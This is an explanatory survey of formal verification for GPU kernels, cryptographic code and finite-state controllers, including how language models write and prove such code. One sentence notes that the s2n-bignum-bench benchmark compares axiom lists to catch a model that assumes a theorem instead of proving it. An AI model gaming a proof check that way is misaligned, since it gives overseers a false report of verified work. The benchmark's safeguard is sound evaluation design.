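On a real GPU the threads run at the same time, in no fixed order. The order can matter if there is a data race, meaning that two threads use the same memory cell with no barrier between them and at least one writes to it. If the programmer forgets the barrier in softmax, thread 0 may read thread 1's cell before thread 1 has filled it. Volta records which threads have used each cell since they last synchronised. Without the barrier, it finds thread 1 writing to a cell that thread 0 has already read and reports the race.

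If Volta finds no race, every possible order of the threads gives the same expressions. Driscoll and colleagues proved this property, called confluence, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Agda. So Volta has to try only one of the very many possible orders. Confluence also covers deadlock, where threads wait for each other forever, because if one order deadlocks, they all do.

### Deciding whether two kernels agree

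FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of the attention operation in language models, computes softmax differently. It reads the inputs one at a time and keeps a running maximum and a running sum. Whenever the maximum rises from m to m′, it multiplies the sum so far by e^(m−m′). With M₁, M₂ and M₃ as the successive maxima, the denominator comes out as

((e^(x₀−M₁) + e^(x₁−M₁))·e^(M₁−M₂) + e^(x₂−M₂))·e^(M₂−M₃) + e^(x₃−M₃).

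Multiplying out the brackets cancels M₁ and M₂ and leaves the simple kernel's denominator times e^(−M₃). The numerator is e^(xᵢ−M₃), which has the same extra factor, so the two fractions are equal. (The calculation doesn't use the fact that M₃ is a maximum. Any number would do.)

Volta automates this. It writes each output as a ratio of two sums of terms p·e^h, cross-multiplies where necessary, and compares coefficients. On the FlashAttention formulas, the general-purpose SMT solver Z3 stopped without an answer after three seconds. When Driscoll and colleagues gave it the rule e^x·e^y = e^(x+y), it ran for more than five minutes and still found no answer. Volta took about 6.4 seconds for the first output cell and typically 0.09 seconds for each later one.

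Volta's procedure is complete over the real numbers, meaning it always reaches the right answer, for a class of kernels that Driscoll and colleagues call structured CTAs (a CTA is a block of threads that share memory). The number of threads, the matrix sizes, every memory address and the outcome of every branch must be known before the kernel receives any data. The outputs must also be sums of terms p·e^h, where p and h are polynomials. A softmax applied to the result of another softmax falls outside the proof because it puts an exponential inside an exponential, though Volta may still handle it. Volta rejects kernels that sort or select the largest values, because the steps they take depend on the data.

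Volta verified three FlashAttention kernels against a naive version, and six optimised matrix multiplications from a well-known tutorial. It also verified machine-written code, including a convolution that a language model had optimised over 13 rounds until it ran at about 180% of PyTorch's speed. That check took 46 seconds, and three matrix multiplications written by Claude Code took less than a minute each. Three of the seven human-written kernels in NVIDIA's tutorial on adding up an array failed verification because they have data races. They assume that threads in a group of 32 stay in step, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees.

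While verifying the convolution, Driscoll and colleagues also found code in which 64 threads read from an array of 48 elements. On the GPUs they tried, the out-of-bounds reads returned zeros and nothing crashed, so tests passed. NVIDIA's memory checker can miss such reads, but Volta rejects them.

These results cover only the first block of threads in each kernel, block 0. The other blocks run the same code with a different block number and usually behave the same way, but blocks at the edge of a matrix may not. The convolution's output is 302,500 columns wide and each block computes a tile 128 columns wide, so the last tile has only 36 columns to fill. Checking block 0 would not reveal a mistake in how the kernel handles this partial tile. Volta could check the other blocks too, but the computation required would grow in proportion to the number of blocks checked.

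### Proofs against the PyTorch definition

Volta's specification is another low-level kernel, which may have bugs of its own. LARK, by Zhang and colleagues, instead compares a kernel with the PyTorch code it is meant to replace, which is a line or two for a matrix multiplication. Language models write the proofs, and Lean checks them.

LARK needs a Lean model of the GPU and of every operation it supports before it can process a kernel. Zhang and colleagues compared each operation's definition with real hardware on random inputs and found that they had defined one instruction as e^x when it computes 2^x. A fixed translator, not a language model, then turns the kernel into Lean data. LARK accepts the translation only if printing that data as text reproduces the original kernel byte for byte.

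The proof has three parts. The first shows that there are no data races. The second restructures the code. A PTX matrix multiplication is about 300 lines of instructions and jumps, and its Lean model follows them one by one, which makes a direct proof very long. A language model therefore divides the program into segments and describes it as nested loops. In one example, twelve instruction positions become a single loop body that runs four times, inside an outer loop that runs sixteen times. Lean must accept a proof that this description behaves exactly like the original, so a bad segmentation can only waste time. In the third part, the language model proves that the segmented program computes what the PyTorch code defines. The loops let it reason about one pass and extend the result to all passes by induction.

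Segmentation doesn't always save tokens. A proof without it used 29% more input tokens on a FlashAttention kernel, but fewer tokens on two short kernels.

Zhang and colleagues took their tasks from KernelCraft, a kernel-writing benchmark whose Level 1 has twelve single operations. Every model tried to verify the same machine-written kernels in three languages: PTX, CUDA (NVIDIA's C++ dialect) and HIP (AMD's equivalent).

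| Model | PTX | CUDA | HIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

The two weakest models proved only kernels that treat each number separately. No model proved the depthwise convolution. On PTX and CUDA, every model also failed on the batched matrix multiplication, at the same proof about a long chain of steps that 32 threads carry out jointly. Zhang and colleagues found nothing wrong with either kernel, so these failures are evidence of the provers' limits, not of errors in the code. Level 2 has five kernels that combine several operations, including FlashAttention. Opus 5.5 proved all five on PTX, and GLM 5.3 proved one.

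GLM 5.3 cost about $73 per proved Level 1 kernel on PTX and CUDA, including failed attempts, which is far more than Volta costs. Each proved kernel comes with a human-readable specification and a Lean-checked proof that covers every thread block. Volta's own implementation has no such proof.

Zhang and colleagues also made 42 faulty kernels by changing one thing in a correct one, such as an operator, an address or a barrier, and LARK rejected them all. Since Lean won't accept a proof of a false statement, this is mainly evidence that the theorem is strong enough to exclude these faults. However, LARK models memory as unbounded, so it could still verify a kernel that computes the right output but also writes somewhere it shouldn't.

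The last experiment used ten kernels from software in real use, such as vLLM, which serves language models. LARK verified nine of them. All ten had to be rewritten first, and nine of the ten rewrites changed what the code does. Most of these changes are small, such as reading a 64-bit index as 32 bits, but the change to vllm-awq-gemm is not. That kernel multiplies by weights compressed to 4 bits, and the version LARK verified omits the decompression.

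The tenth kernel, a softmax from Andrej Karpathy's llm.c, has a data race. Threads that run past the end of a row read its last cell instead, which another thread may be writing to at the same time. They then discard the value, so the output is still correct and no test would detect the race. LARK's condition forbids even harmless overlaps like this one. After a one-line change removed that read, Opus 5.5 proved the kernel correct.

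LARK does not support some features that current kernels use heavily, including asynchronous memory transfers and the 16-bit format bf16. Even so, 14 of its 17 verified PTX kernels run faster on an NVIDIA H100 than those generated by PyTorch's own compiler.

### One output at a time

Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, begin with a bug that tests almost never find. A language model had replaced two steps of a PyTorch program with one kernel that should add up 64 numbers. Its loop stopped one step early, so it added only 32. The program then applies GELU, which is nearly zero for very negative inputs. On the benchmark's random inputs, both the full sum and the half sum are very negative, so GELU maps both to nearly zero. Across 400,000 simulated outputs, the largest error was 0.0005, below the benchmark's tolerance of 0.01.

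Two programs A and B are equivalent if A(x)[ℓ] = B(x)[ℓ] for every input x and every output position ℓ. While a test compares all positions for one input, Biberstein and colleagues' tool, Dirigo, fixes one position and uses an SMT solver to check it for all inputs. Fixing the position makes the problem much easier because every address and loop bound that leads to that output becomes a plain number. In the example, the solver only has to find inputs for which a sum of 64 terms and a sum of 32 terms give different results after GELU. To prove full equivalence, Dirigo repeats this for every position.

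That often takes too long. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that it would take up to seven years for some programs. They therefore rely on what they call the Output-Space Hypothesis, which holds that a bug may show up on very few inputs but can affect most output positions. If so, checking a handful of positions should be enough to find it.

Biberstein and colleagues tried Dirigo on 6,988 programs written by language-model agents, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. It found bugs in 600 of them, or 8.6%. Of these, 374 break the rules of GPU programming, mostly through data races, and 226 compute the wrong result. For each of the 226, Dirigo produced an input on which the real program gives a visibly wrong answer. Another 3,341 programs were correct at every position Dirigo reached, and they report complete proofs, covering all positions, for 1,646 of these. Dirigo ran out of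 time on 1,175 programs and could not handle the remaining 1,872.

The hypothesis fit these programs well. In 213 of the 226 cases, the bug appeared at every sampled position. But a search that samples a few positions will mostly find bugs that affect many positions, and it would usually miss one confined to a single cell in a million. The sample is also less varied than it looks because 135 of the 226 bugs come from just three tasks. Dirigo is very good at finding bugs quickly, and it reported 97% of the 600 within two minutes, but a clean result on five positions is a proof about only those five.

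Unlike Volta, Dirigo handles programs that mix PyTorch operations with several kernels. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that Volta could check only about 242 of the 6,988 programs, even if it accepted individual PyTorch operations as references.

### Equivalent over which numbers?

LARK and Dirigo, like Volta, treat floating-point numbers as real numbers, so two "equivalent" kernels can behave very differently.

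Two softmax kernels can be equivalent over the real numbers but give different results in floating-point arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and e^x passes that limit near x = 88.7. Given the inputs 100, 0, 0 and 0, the simple kernel computes e^100 as infinity, divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN where the answer should be almost exactly 1. The FlashAttention version subtracts the maximum first and returns 1. Volta proves the two kernels equivalent, which they are over the real numbers. It would also prove them equivalent if a language model rewrote the FlashAttention version as the simple one and so introduced the overflow.

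Volta can miss a loss of precision in the same way, because it treats a conversion from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers as if it changed nothing. A 16-bit floating-point number has 11 significant bits, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. A kernel that adds up 4,096 ones in this format, one after another, returns 2,048. Over the reals it returns 4,096, like the original. Narrow formats are faster, so an optimiser might well make this change.

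One could instead try to prove a limit on the rounding error. Driscoll and colleagues argue that such limits are of little use for reordered matrix operations, because contrived inputs make the worst-case error enormous. Zhang and colleagues supplement the proof with an ordinary test against PyTorch and report its tolerance. This combination is sensible because the proof would catch the half sum that GELU hides, and a test with large inputs would catch the overflow. Neither method covers rounding errors on untested inputs.

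Dirigo uses an even looser definition of "equivalent". By default, it treats a common approximation of GELU as equal to GELU, although the two differ slightly even over the reals. The setting is reasonable because programmers make that substitution on purpose, but readers of the result need to know about it.

### Arithmetic that has to be exact

In cryptography, a result that is off by even one is wrong. But the arithmetic uses integers, and hardware computes with integers exactly unless an operation overflows.

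Curve25519, a widely used method for agreeing on secret keys, works with integers modulo the prime p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. These are too long for a 64-bit processor, so a typical program splits each number into five pieces of about 51 bits:

x = x₀ + 2⁵¹x₁ + 2¹⁰²x₂ + 2¹⁵³x₃ + 2²⁰⁴x₄.

When the program multiplies x by y, the product x₁y₄ has weight 2⁵¹ · 2²⁰⁴ = 2²⁵⁵, which equals 19 modulo p. So the program can multiply it by 19 and add it to the lowest piece, which becomes

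x₀y₀ + 19(x₁y₄ + x₂y₃ + x₃y₂ + x₄y₁).

A proof needs the polynomial identity, which a computer checks by expanding it, and a bound showing that the arithmetic doesn't overflow. If every piece is below 2⁵², each product is below 2¹⁰⁴ and the whole expression is below 77 · 2¹⁰⁴, which fits easily into 128 bits. The processor's results then equal the exact integer values, so the identity holds for the numbers it computes.

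Fiat-Crypto, a code generator developed at MIT in the proof assistant Rocq, produces verified modular arithmetic code for many primes. Its developers proved general algorithms correct once, for any suitable modulus and any way of splitting large numbers into smaller parts. Fiat-Crypto specialises these algorithms into straight-line code for a particular prime and word size, checks a bound for every intermediate value, and produces a proof that the code computes correctly modulo that prime. No person or language model writes the code, so there is nothing to repair. BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in Google's Chrome browser, contains code made this way.

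Hand-written assembly can be faster still, but verifying it means proving the instructions themselves correct. Amazon Web Services does this for its library s2n-bignum, using the proof assistant HOL Light. The proofs are long. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) reports a 2,303-line correctness proof for a 1,033-instruction routine that computes inverses modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19, or 2,633 lines if the proof also shows that the routine's timing doesn't depend on secrets.

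*s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Lee et al., 2026) turns this library into a test for language models. It gives a model the statements of 2,284 theorems without their proofs, and the model has to supply the proofs. Some theorems are small facts about machine words, for example that "p or not q" equals "not (not p and q)" bit by bit. The hardest 859 state that a whole ARM or x86 routine is correct. To prove one of these, a model has to divide the routine into sections, work out what each section does to the registers and memory, and show that the final state holds the right number. HOL Light then checks the proof, with a time limit between two minutes and three hours. The benchmark also compares the list of axioms before and after, to catch a model that assumes a theorem instead of proving it.

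In the published baseline from March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 4.4% of the problems at medium effort and 5.3% at high effort. It solved none of the 859 whole-routine theorems.

These figures are probably a poor guide to what models can do now. GPT-5.3-Codex saw only the statement of each theorem, had one attempt, and could not run HOL Light or see an error message. Two thirds of its answers did not compile. In LARK, models revised their proofs over many rounds of Lean's feedback and succeeded on programs that are also close to machine code. Models have also improved a good deal since March. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of formally verified mathematics, four models scored 100% by the end of October. That result doesn't carry over directly, because mathematics problems don't involve registers or memory. Still, a current model with access to HOL Light would very likely score much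 higher on Rao and colleagues' benchmark.

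## Exhaustive checking of finite-state machines

Unlike a numerical kernel, code that reacts to events, such as a web shop's order system, may run forever, and no single formula describes what it does. But if the code has finitely many states, a computer can visit every state the code can reach.

The mathematical description of such code is a transition system, which has a set of states, one or more starting states, and steps that lead from one state to another. A finite-state machine is a transition system with finitely many states. *Model Checking*, a tutorial by Merz, also requires every state to have a successor, so a system that stops is modeled as repeating its last state forever.

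### An order controller with a bug

The controller in this example handles one order. Its state records the phase (cart, paying, packing, shipped or cancelled), whether the customer has paid, and the number of retries, from 0 to 3. That makes 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 states. The order starts in the cart, unpaid, with no retries.

| Event | Phase before | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| checkout | cart | phase becomes paying |
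| back | paying | phase becomes cart |
| accepted | paying | phase becomes packing, paid becomes yes |
| declined, fewer than 3 retries | paying | retries goes up by 1 |
| declined, 3 retries | paying | phase becomes packing |
| dispatch | packing | phase becomes shipped |
| refund | packing | phase becomes cancelled, paid becomes no |

The controller should never ship an unpaid order, but when the bank declines the card for the fourth time, it starts packing instead of cancelling. This is an easy mistake for a programmer or a language model to make. The code tries the card in a loop and starts packing when the loop ends, even if it ended because the attempts ran out. A test with one declined attempt still passes. If the bank declines one attempt in twenty, independently, about one order in 160,000 triggers the bug.

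Breadth-first search finds it at once:

```python
def check(start, successors, bad):
    parent = {start: None}
    queue = deque([start])
    while queue:
        state = queue.popleft()
        if bad(state):
            return path(state, parent)
        for nxt in successors(state):
            if nxt not in parent:
                parent[nxt] = state
                queue.append(nxt)
    return "property holds"
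```

The search visits the starting state, then all states one step away, then all states two steps away, and so on. It must stop, because each state enters the queue at most once. When it meets a bad state, it follows the `parent` links back to the start. The resulting run is as short as possible, since the search has already visited everything closer to the start:

```
step  event      phase     paid  retries
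0     (start)    cart      no    0
1     checkout   paying    no    0
2     declined   paying    no    1
3     declined   paying    no    2
4     declined   paying    no    3
5     declined   packing   no    3
6     dispatch   shipped   no    3
```

If the fourth refusal cancels the order, as it should, the search visits 20 states, finds no bad one and stops. This proves that no bad state can occur, because the other 20 states are unreachable.

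### Formulas about whole runs

In temporal logic, the operator G means "always from now on" and F means "eventually". Two requirements for the controller are

G ¬(shipped ∧ ¬paid)

G (paying → F (shipped ∨ cancelled)).

The first is the safety property the search has just checked. The second is a liveness property: whenever an order is in the paying phase, the controller eventually ships or cancels it. Checking states one at a time can't determine whether this holds, because a violation is an infinite run in which no single state is wrong.

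A model checker instead looks for a run that satisfies the negation, F (paying ∧ G ¬(shipped ∨ cancelled)). In such a run, the order is in the paying phase at some point and is never shipped or cancelled from then on. The checker translates this formula into a Büchi automaton, a machine that reads an infinite run state by state. Here the automaton needs two locations, A and B. It starts in A and can stay there whatever it reads, but it may also move to B when it reads a state in the paying phase. It can stay in B only while the order is neither shipped nor cancelled. B is accepting, meaning that the automaton accepts a run if some way of reading it passes through B infinitely often.

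Merz describes the general translation, in which each location is a set of subformulas that must be true of the rest of the run. For "p until q", either q is true now, or p is true now and "p until q" must be true in the next state. A run could satisfy this rule forever without q ever becoming true, so the accepting locations are chosen to exclude such runs.

The checker then runs the controller and the automaton together, producing a graph whose nodes each pair a controller state with an automaton location. The property fails exactly when the graph has a reachable pair with an accepting location and a path from that pair back to itself. An infinite run through finitely many pairs must repeat some of them, so any violated property has a violation that is a path leading into a loop. A standard algorithm uses two nested depth-first searches, one to find accepting pairs and one to look for a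 way back to them.

For the repaired controller, this search finds a loop in which the customer alternates between checkout and back forever, so the order stays open. The shop has to decide whether this is a bug. If it isn't, the property holds under the added assumption that the customer goes back only finitely often. The proof also implicitly assumes that the bank always answers, because no rule in the table lets an order wait in the paying phase.

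These two formulas are written in LTL (linear temporal logic), whose formulas must hold on every run. CTL (computation tree logic) can also express that a certain kind of run exists. For example, the CTL formula AG (paying → EF shipped), which has no LTL equivalent, means that from every reachable state in the paying phase, the order can still be shipped. To check it, a computer searches backwards from the shipped states and marks every state that can reach one. However, CTL cannot express some fairness assumptions, including the one that the customer goes back only finitely often.

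Model checking a CTL formula takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. For LTL, the time is also proportional to the size of the model but exponential in the length of the formula, because a formula of length n may need an automaton with 2^O(n) locations. In practice, formulas are short, so the size of the model limits both methods.

### Comparing two machines

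A model checker can check that a new controller behaves like the old one by feeding both the same events and treating the pair as one machine. Equivalence then becomes the safety property that the two controllers always show the same phase and payment status. This works directly when the event determines the next state, as it does here. Comparing the faulty controller with the repaired one gives a five-step run of one checkout and four refusals, after which one is packing and the other has cancelled.

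The two machines being compared may store their data differently. Suppose a language model rewrites the controller so that it counts the remaining retries down from 3. There are 40 × 40 = 1,600 pairs of states, but only 20 are reachable, and in all of them the two counters add up to 3. A checker that can visit all the pairs doesn't need this relation as an input, but when there are too many pairs to visit, finding such a relation is the hard part of the proof.

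*Agentic-IC3* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction to check a security property. It runs two copies of one circuit, allows an operand to differ between them in certain cases, and requires both copies to finish at the same time. If they do, the circuit's timing reveals nothing about those differences.

### How the number of states grows

Changing the retry counter to a 32-bit integer raises the number of possible states to 5 × 2 × 2³², or about 4.3 × 10¹⁰. At five bytes each, storing them would take about 215 gigabytes. With two such integers there are about 1.8 × 10²⁰ states, and a computer that visited a billion per second would need more than 5,800 years to visit them all. This is called the state explosion problem because the model grows exponentially with the number of bits in the program's variables. An algorithm whose running time is linear in the size of the model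 can therefore still be too slow to use.

But breadth-first search visits only reachable states. If the controller still stops after three retries, the search visits the same 20 states as before, however wide the counter is. The problem arises when the counter actually reaches all those values, for example because the shop's owner can set the limit to any number.

Running several threads at once also increases the number of cases to check. Three threads of ten steps each can interleave in 30!/(10!)³ ways, about 5.6 × 10¹². A checker that stores the states it has visited doesn't have to follow each interleaving separately. If a state consists only of each thread's position, there are 11³ = 1,331 states. But ten such threads have 11¹⁰ states, about 2.6 × 10¹⁰, and shared data multiplies the number further.

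### Storing sets instead of states

A short formula can describe a very large set of states. The formula "shipped and unpaid" describes four states of the original controller and 2³² states of the version with a 32-bit counter. Symbolic model checking computes with such formulas. It starts with a formula for the set of initial states, adds all their successors in one operation, and repeats this until the set stops growing.

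The classic data structure for this is the binary decision diagram (BDD). It tests the bits of a state one at a time in a fixed order, skips tests that make no difference, and stores identical parts once. Three bits can encode the five phases and one bit the payment, so the diagram for "shipped and unpaid" needs at most four tests. For a given order of the bits, every set has exactly one diagram, so the checker can immediately detect whether the set has stopped growing.

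Merz reports that symbolic model checkers have handled systems with more than 10¹⁰⁰ states, but about 330 bits of memory are enough to produce that many states, and a realistic chip has far more. The systems also had a regular structure. The binary decision diagram for the carry when adding two n-bit numbers grows linearly with n if the variable order alternates between the bits of the two numbers, but exponentially if all the bits of one number come first. Finding the best order is NP-hard, and for multiplication every order leads to exponential growth. Message queues cause similar problems. Biere (2003) identifies the growth of these diagrams as the method's main bottleneck, because available memory limits the size of the circuits it can handle.

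### Skipping redundant orders

If two threads each change only their own variables, the order of their steps doesn't affect the result. Partial-order reduction uses this to explore one order instead of all of them. For three completely independent threads, checking one of the 5.6 × 10¹² interleavings is enough. Volta, the kernel checker from the previous section, uses the same idea when it runs the threads of a race-free kernel in a single order.

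In less regular programs, it is hard to tell which orders are safe to skip. Suppose one process can either close a connection or exchange data with a second process, which must first open its own end. A checker that explores only the orders where closing comes first never reaches the exchange and misses any bug in it, even though closing and opening don't affect each other. A correct reduction must also consider actions that are not yet possible. It must not postpone an action forever either, which could happen if another process kept looping. Practical tools use cautious rules that they can check from the program text, for example that two actions of different processes are independent if they share no variables. These rules let the checker skip many orders when processes rarely interact, but none when they synchronise at every step.

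### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking looks only for violations within k steps. It makes k + 1 copies of the state variables, s₀ to s_k, and gives a solver the formula

Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(s_(k−1), s_k) ∧ ¬P(s_k),

where Init describes the starting states, T the possible steps and P the property. Any solution is a failing run. For a machine made of bits, a SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables, is enough.

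For the faulty order controller, the formula has no solution for k from 0 to 5, and at k = 6 the solver finds the run that ships an unpaid order. A check that stopped at k = 5 would have found no error, and its result would have been correct only as a bounded proof, which covers runs up to a stated length. With a limit of N retries, the shortest failing run has N + 3 steps. If N is a million, the formula needs more than a million copies of the state.

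For a finite machine, a large enough bound always lets bounded model checking cover every reachable state. A shortest path to a bad state never visits the same state twice, so 39 steps are enough for a machine with 40 states. Every reachable state in the repaired controller is within six steps of the start, but showing this takes a separate analysis. With the 32-bit counter, the bound from counting states exceeds 40 billion steps. Bounded model checking finds bugs well, but Bradley's *Understanding IC3* calls it "practically incomplete".

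### Proving that no violation can ever occur

Induction can prove a property for runs of every length without following each run. A condition is an inductive invariant if it holds in every starting state and every step preserves it. A true property is often not inductive. For example, "Shipped orders are paid" holds in the repaired controller, but a state with an unpaid order in the packing phase also satisfies it and leads to a violation in one step. A proof by induction therefore has to show that this state can never occur.

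The technique of k-induction strengthens the argument by considering several states in a row. It first checks that the property holds in the first k states of every run. It then checks that any k consecutive states satisfying the property lead only to states that also satisfy it. The unpaid order in the packing phase is a counterexample when k = 1. No step of the repaired controller leads into that state, so setting k = 2 leaves no counterexample and proves the property.

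Now suppose packing takes 1,000 clock ticks before the parcel can go out. A chain of 1,001 impossible states, all unpaid orders in the packing phase, then leads to a violation, so the proof succeeds only when k reaches 1,002. If the clock can also pause, one of these states can repeat forever, and no k works unless the tool requires the k states to be different. With that requirement, some k always works for a finite machine, but it may be too large to be practical.

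IC3, also called property-directed reachability (PDR), is an algorithm that searches for extra facts that make the property inductive. It maintains a sequence of sets of states, F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, where F₀ contains exactly the starting states. Each Fᵢ contains every state reachable within i steps, and perhaps some unreachable ones. Each set is contained in the next, and one step from Fᵢ always leads into Fᵢ₊₁. Every completed set contains only states that satisfy the property. If two neighbouring sets are equal, no step leads out of them, so the set is an inductive invariant and the proof is complete (TU Graz lecture slides, 2026).

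In the repaired controller, the solver might find that F₁ still contains the state (packing, unpaid, 2 retries), which leads to a violation. It then checks whether that state can directly follow a starting state. It can't, so IC3 may remove the state from F₁. Removing states one at a time would be no better than listing them all, so IC3 tries to drop parts of the state's description. Dropping "2 retries" leaves "packing and unpaid", and removing all such states at once gives the lemma "every order being packed is paid". The lemma also holds after every further step, so F₁ and F₂ become equal and the proof is complete. The same lemma works with a 32-bit counter or a clock of 1,000 ticks.

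IC3 could also have dropped "unpaid" and learned the lemma that no order is being packed. That lemma is true after one step but false after two, so it is no use for F₂ and the search has to continue. Fan and colleagues found the same problem in their circuit with two copies. A conventional IC3 tool learned that one bit of the first copy's state is zero, which later becomes false. A language model given the circuit's source code proposed that the two copies are always in the same state, which is always true and explains why they finish together.

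Their tool lets the language model propose such lemmas, and a solver checks each one before the proof uses it. It solved 10 of 14 benchmarks within an hour each, including four that none of three conventional tools solved. Fourteen is a small sample, but a model that can read the source plausibly has an advantage here, because most leading tools work on individual bits, where stating that two n-bit registers are equal takes 2n separate conditions.

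IC3 has other weaknesses. Goldberg (2018) points out in *Improving Convergence Rate Of IC3* that, even for a small machine, the basic version may build more sets than the steps needed to reach the farthest state. Su, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* that their tool, rIC3, is relatively inefficient on arithmetic and can't handle arrays. To cover for the weaknesses of any one method, the competition version of rIC3 runs 16 searches in parallel, of which 11 use variants of IC3, four use bounded model checking and one uses k-induction.

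### What current tools can solve

The Hardware Model Checking Competition gives each tool one hour per problem on a machine with 16 cores and 120 GB of memory. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025) report the 2025 results in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)*.

| Kind of problem | Problems | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, single bits | 330 | 274 (83%) |
| Liveness, single bits | 264 | 220 (83%) |
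| Safety, machine words | 330 | 267 (81%) |
| Safety, machine words and arrays | 310 | 165 (53%) |

The organisers had removed the safety problems that every entrant solved within ten seconds, so these rates probably understate how often the tools succeed on everyday designs. Arrays are much harder, because even a small memory adds thousands of bits to the state.

Of the 274 problems rIC3 solved in the first row, it proved that the property holds for 175 and found a violation in the other 99. The competition requires evidence for both kinds of result. For a violation, the tool supplies the failing run, and a simulator replays it. For a proof, the tool supplies a certificate that contains an inductive invariant (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*). An independent checker confirms that the invariant is inductive and implies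 the property. In 2024, checking all of rIC3's certificates added 34% to its running time.

These checks are worth the time, since 9 of the 992 certificates for safe circuits were wrong in 2025. The checks also distinguish a proof from a search that found no error. A tool that has searched 50 steps without finding an error, or has run out of time, has not produced an invariant. When a language model reports that a model checker "passed", it is therefore worth asking whether the tool produced an invariant or checked every reachable state, and if it did neither, how far it searched.

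### When exhaustive checking is practical

Exhaustive checking works best when only a few variables determine what happens next. An order's price and the customer's address don't affect the controller's phase, so the model can leave them out. If the code mixes price calculations with phase decisions, somebody must separate them first.

Sometimes the control logic uses a piece of data for only one test. The controller uses its counter only to check whether any retries remain, so a true-or-false flag can replace the counter. When the bank declines a card, the flag may switch to "none left" or stay unchanged, and the checker tries both. This abstraction has only 20 possible states, and its runs include every run of the real controller, whatever the retry limit. A proof that the abstraction never ships an unpaid order therefore also applies to the controller. But the abstraction also allows runs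 in which the bank declines the card forever and the retries never run out. The checker would report these as violations of the liveness property, although the real counter makes them impossible.

The model must also include everything the program interacts with, usually by allowing this environment to take any of its possible actions at each step. Merz illustrates this with the Needham–Schroeder protocol, in which Alice and Bob exchange encrypted random numbers to confirm each other's identity. The model includes an intruder with no fixed plan, who can intercept any message, replay it, or build a new one from what he has learned. The model checker SPIN finds an attack in a fraction of a second. Alice starts a conversation with the intruder, who uses her random number to start one with Bob in her name. The intruder can't read Bob's reply, which is encrypted for Alice, so he forwards it to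 her. She decrypts it and sends Bob's number back to the intruder, who passes it on to Bob. Bob now believes he is talking to Alice.

Model checking first revealed this flaw about 17 years after the protocol was published. Adding Bob's name to his reply prevents the attack, and SPIN then confirms that the requirements hold. In Merz's model, however, Alice and Bob each take part in only one conversation and the intruder can store only one message, so the check would miss an attack that needs two conversations with Bob.

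## Model checking code written by language models

A language model can help with model checking in two ways. It can turn a written description into a state machine that a checker can explore directly. The hard part is deciding what the state machine should do. It can also write a model of existing code, but the checker's result then applies to the code only if the model matches it, and often it doesn't.

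### Building a machine from a description

*LLM-FSM* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models build finite-state machines, using 1,000 hardware controllers with 4 to 59 states. To create each controller, a program generates a random graph of states and transitions. A language model turns the graph into a plausible device, such as a controller that reads from a flash chip, by naming the states and choosing the signals that trigger each transition. It writes the result to a structured file. A script checks that the file still contains the original graph, and a fixed translator turns the file into a circuit. The language model then describes the machine in prose without naming the states.

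The task is fair only if the prose determines the machine. The language model therefore rebuilds the file from the prose and a list of state names, and the translator turns the rebuilt file into a second circuit. Yosys feeds both circuits the same inputs and uses a SAT solver to look for a sequence on which their outputs differ. This comparison, described in the previous section, typically takes about 30 seconds. Of 1,411 descriptions, 1,085 passed. The pass rate was 95.7% for the smallest machines and 62.4% for the largest. An ambiguous sentence can still pass if the language model reads it the same way both times, though Wu and colleagues found no such case in the 20 examples they inspected by hand.

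They then had 18 language models, all from 2025, write circuits from the descriptions.

| States | Average number of transitions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Average of all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–14 | 12 | 95.5% | 93.1% | 65.2% |
| 14–27 | 32 | 79.3% | 79.6% | 41.2% |
| 27–59 | 65 | 70.0% | 59.8% | 21.5% |

Accuracy falls steeply, but a larger machine also has more transitions to get wrong. If Sonnet 4.5 got each transition wrong with probability 0.6%, independently of the others, it would build 93%, 82% and 68% of the machines correctly, which is close to what it did. So each transition is probably not much harder in a large machine than in a small one. Newer language models should have a lower error rate, but they will still make a mistake in a big enough machine.

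Wu and colleagues graded the answers by simulation, using test inputs that take the reference machine through each of its transitions at least once, plus some random inputs. These tests can miss an extra transition that the language model added by mistake if only an unusual combination of signals triggers it, whereas the SAT-based comparison would find it.

### When there is no reference machine

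Outside a benchmark, there is usually no correct machine to compare with, so a common shortcut is to let a language model write the properties too, and then run a model checker. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, measured how reliable this is by having language models formalise the requirements of four hardware designs, including a queue and an arbiter that shares a resource between several users. In 56 of the 244 cases where a design violated a requirement, the model checker still produced a valid proof of the property written for that requirement, because the property did not match the requirement's meaning.

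The Formal Context Protocol (FCP) has two separate instances of a language model formalise each requirement without seeing the design or each other's work. In the strictest practical setting, it accepts a requirement only if two proof engines confirm it and the two formalisations are equivalent whenever all the other requirements hold.

| Rule for accepting a requirement | Accepted on correct designs | Accepted although violated |
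|---|---|---|
| The checker proves one formalisation | 92 of 104 | 56 of 244 |
| The checker proves both | 77 of 104 | 10 of 244 |
| Both are also equivalent, given all other requirements | 31 of 104 | 0 of 244 |

The last rule made no mistakes in this study, but it leaves 73 of the 104 for a person to review. Most of that work may be worthwhile, since all 45 disagreements between the two formalisations were real errors. Agreement was less reliable, because in 2 of 11 cases both instances had misread the same ambiguous sentence.

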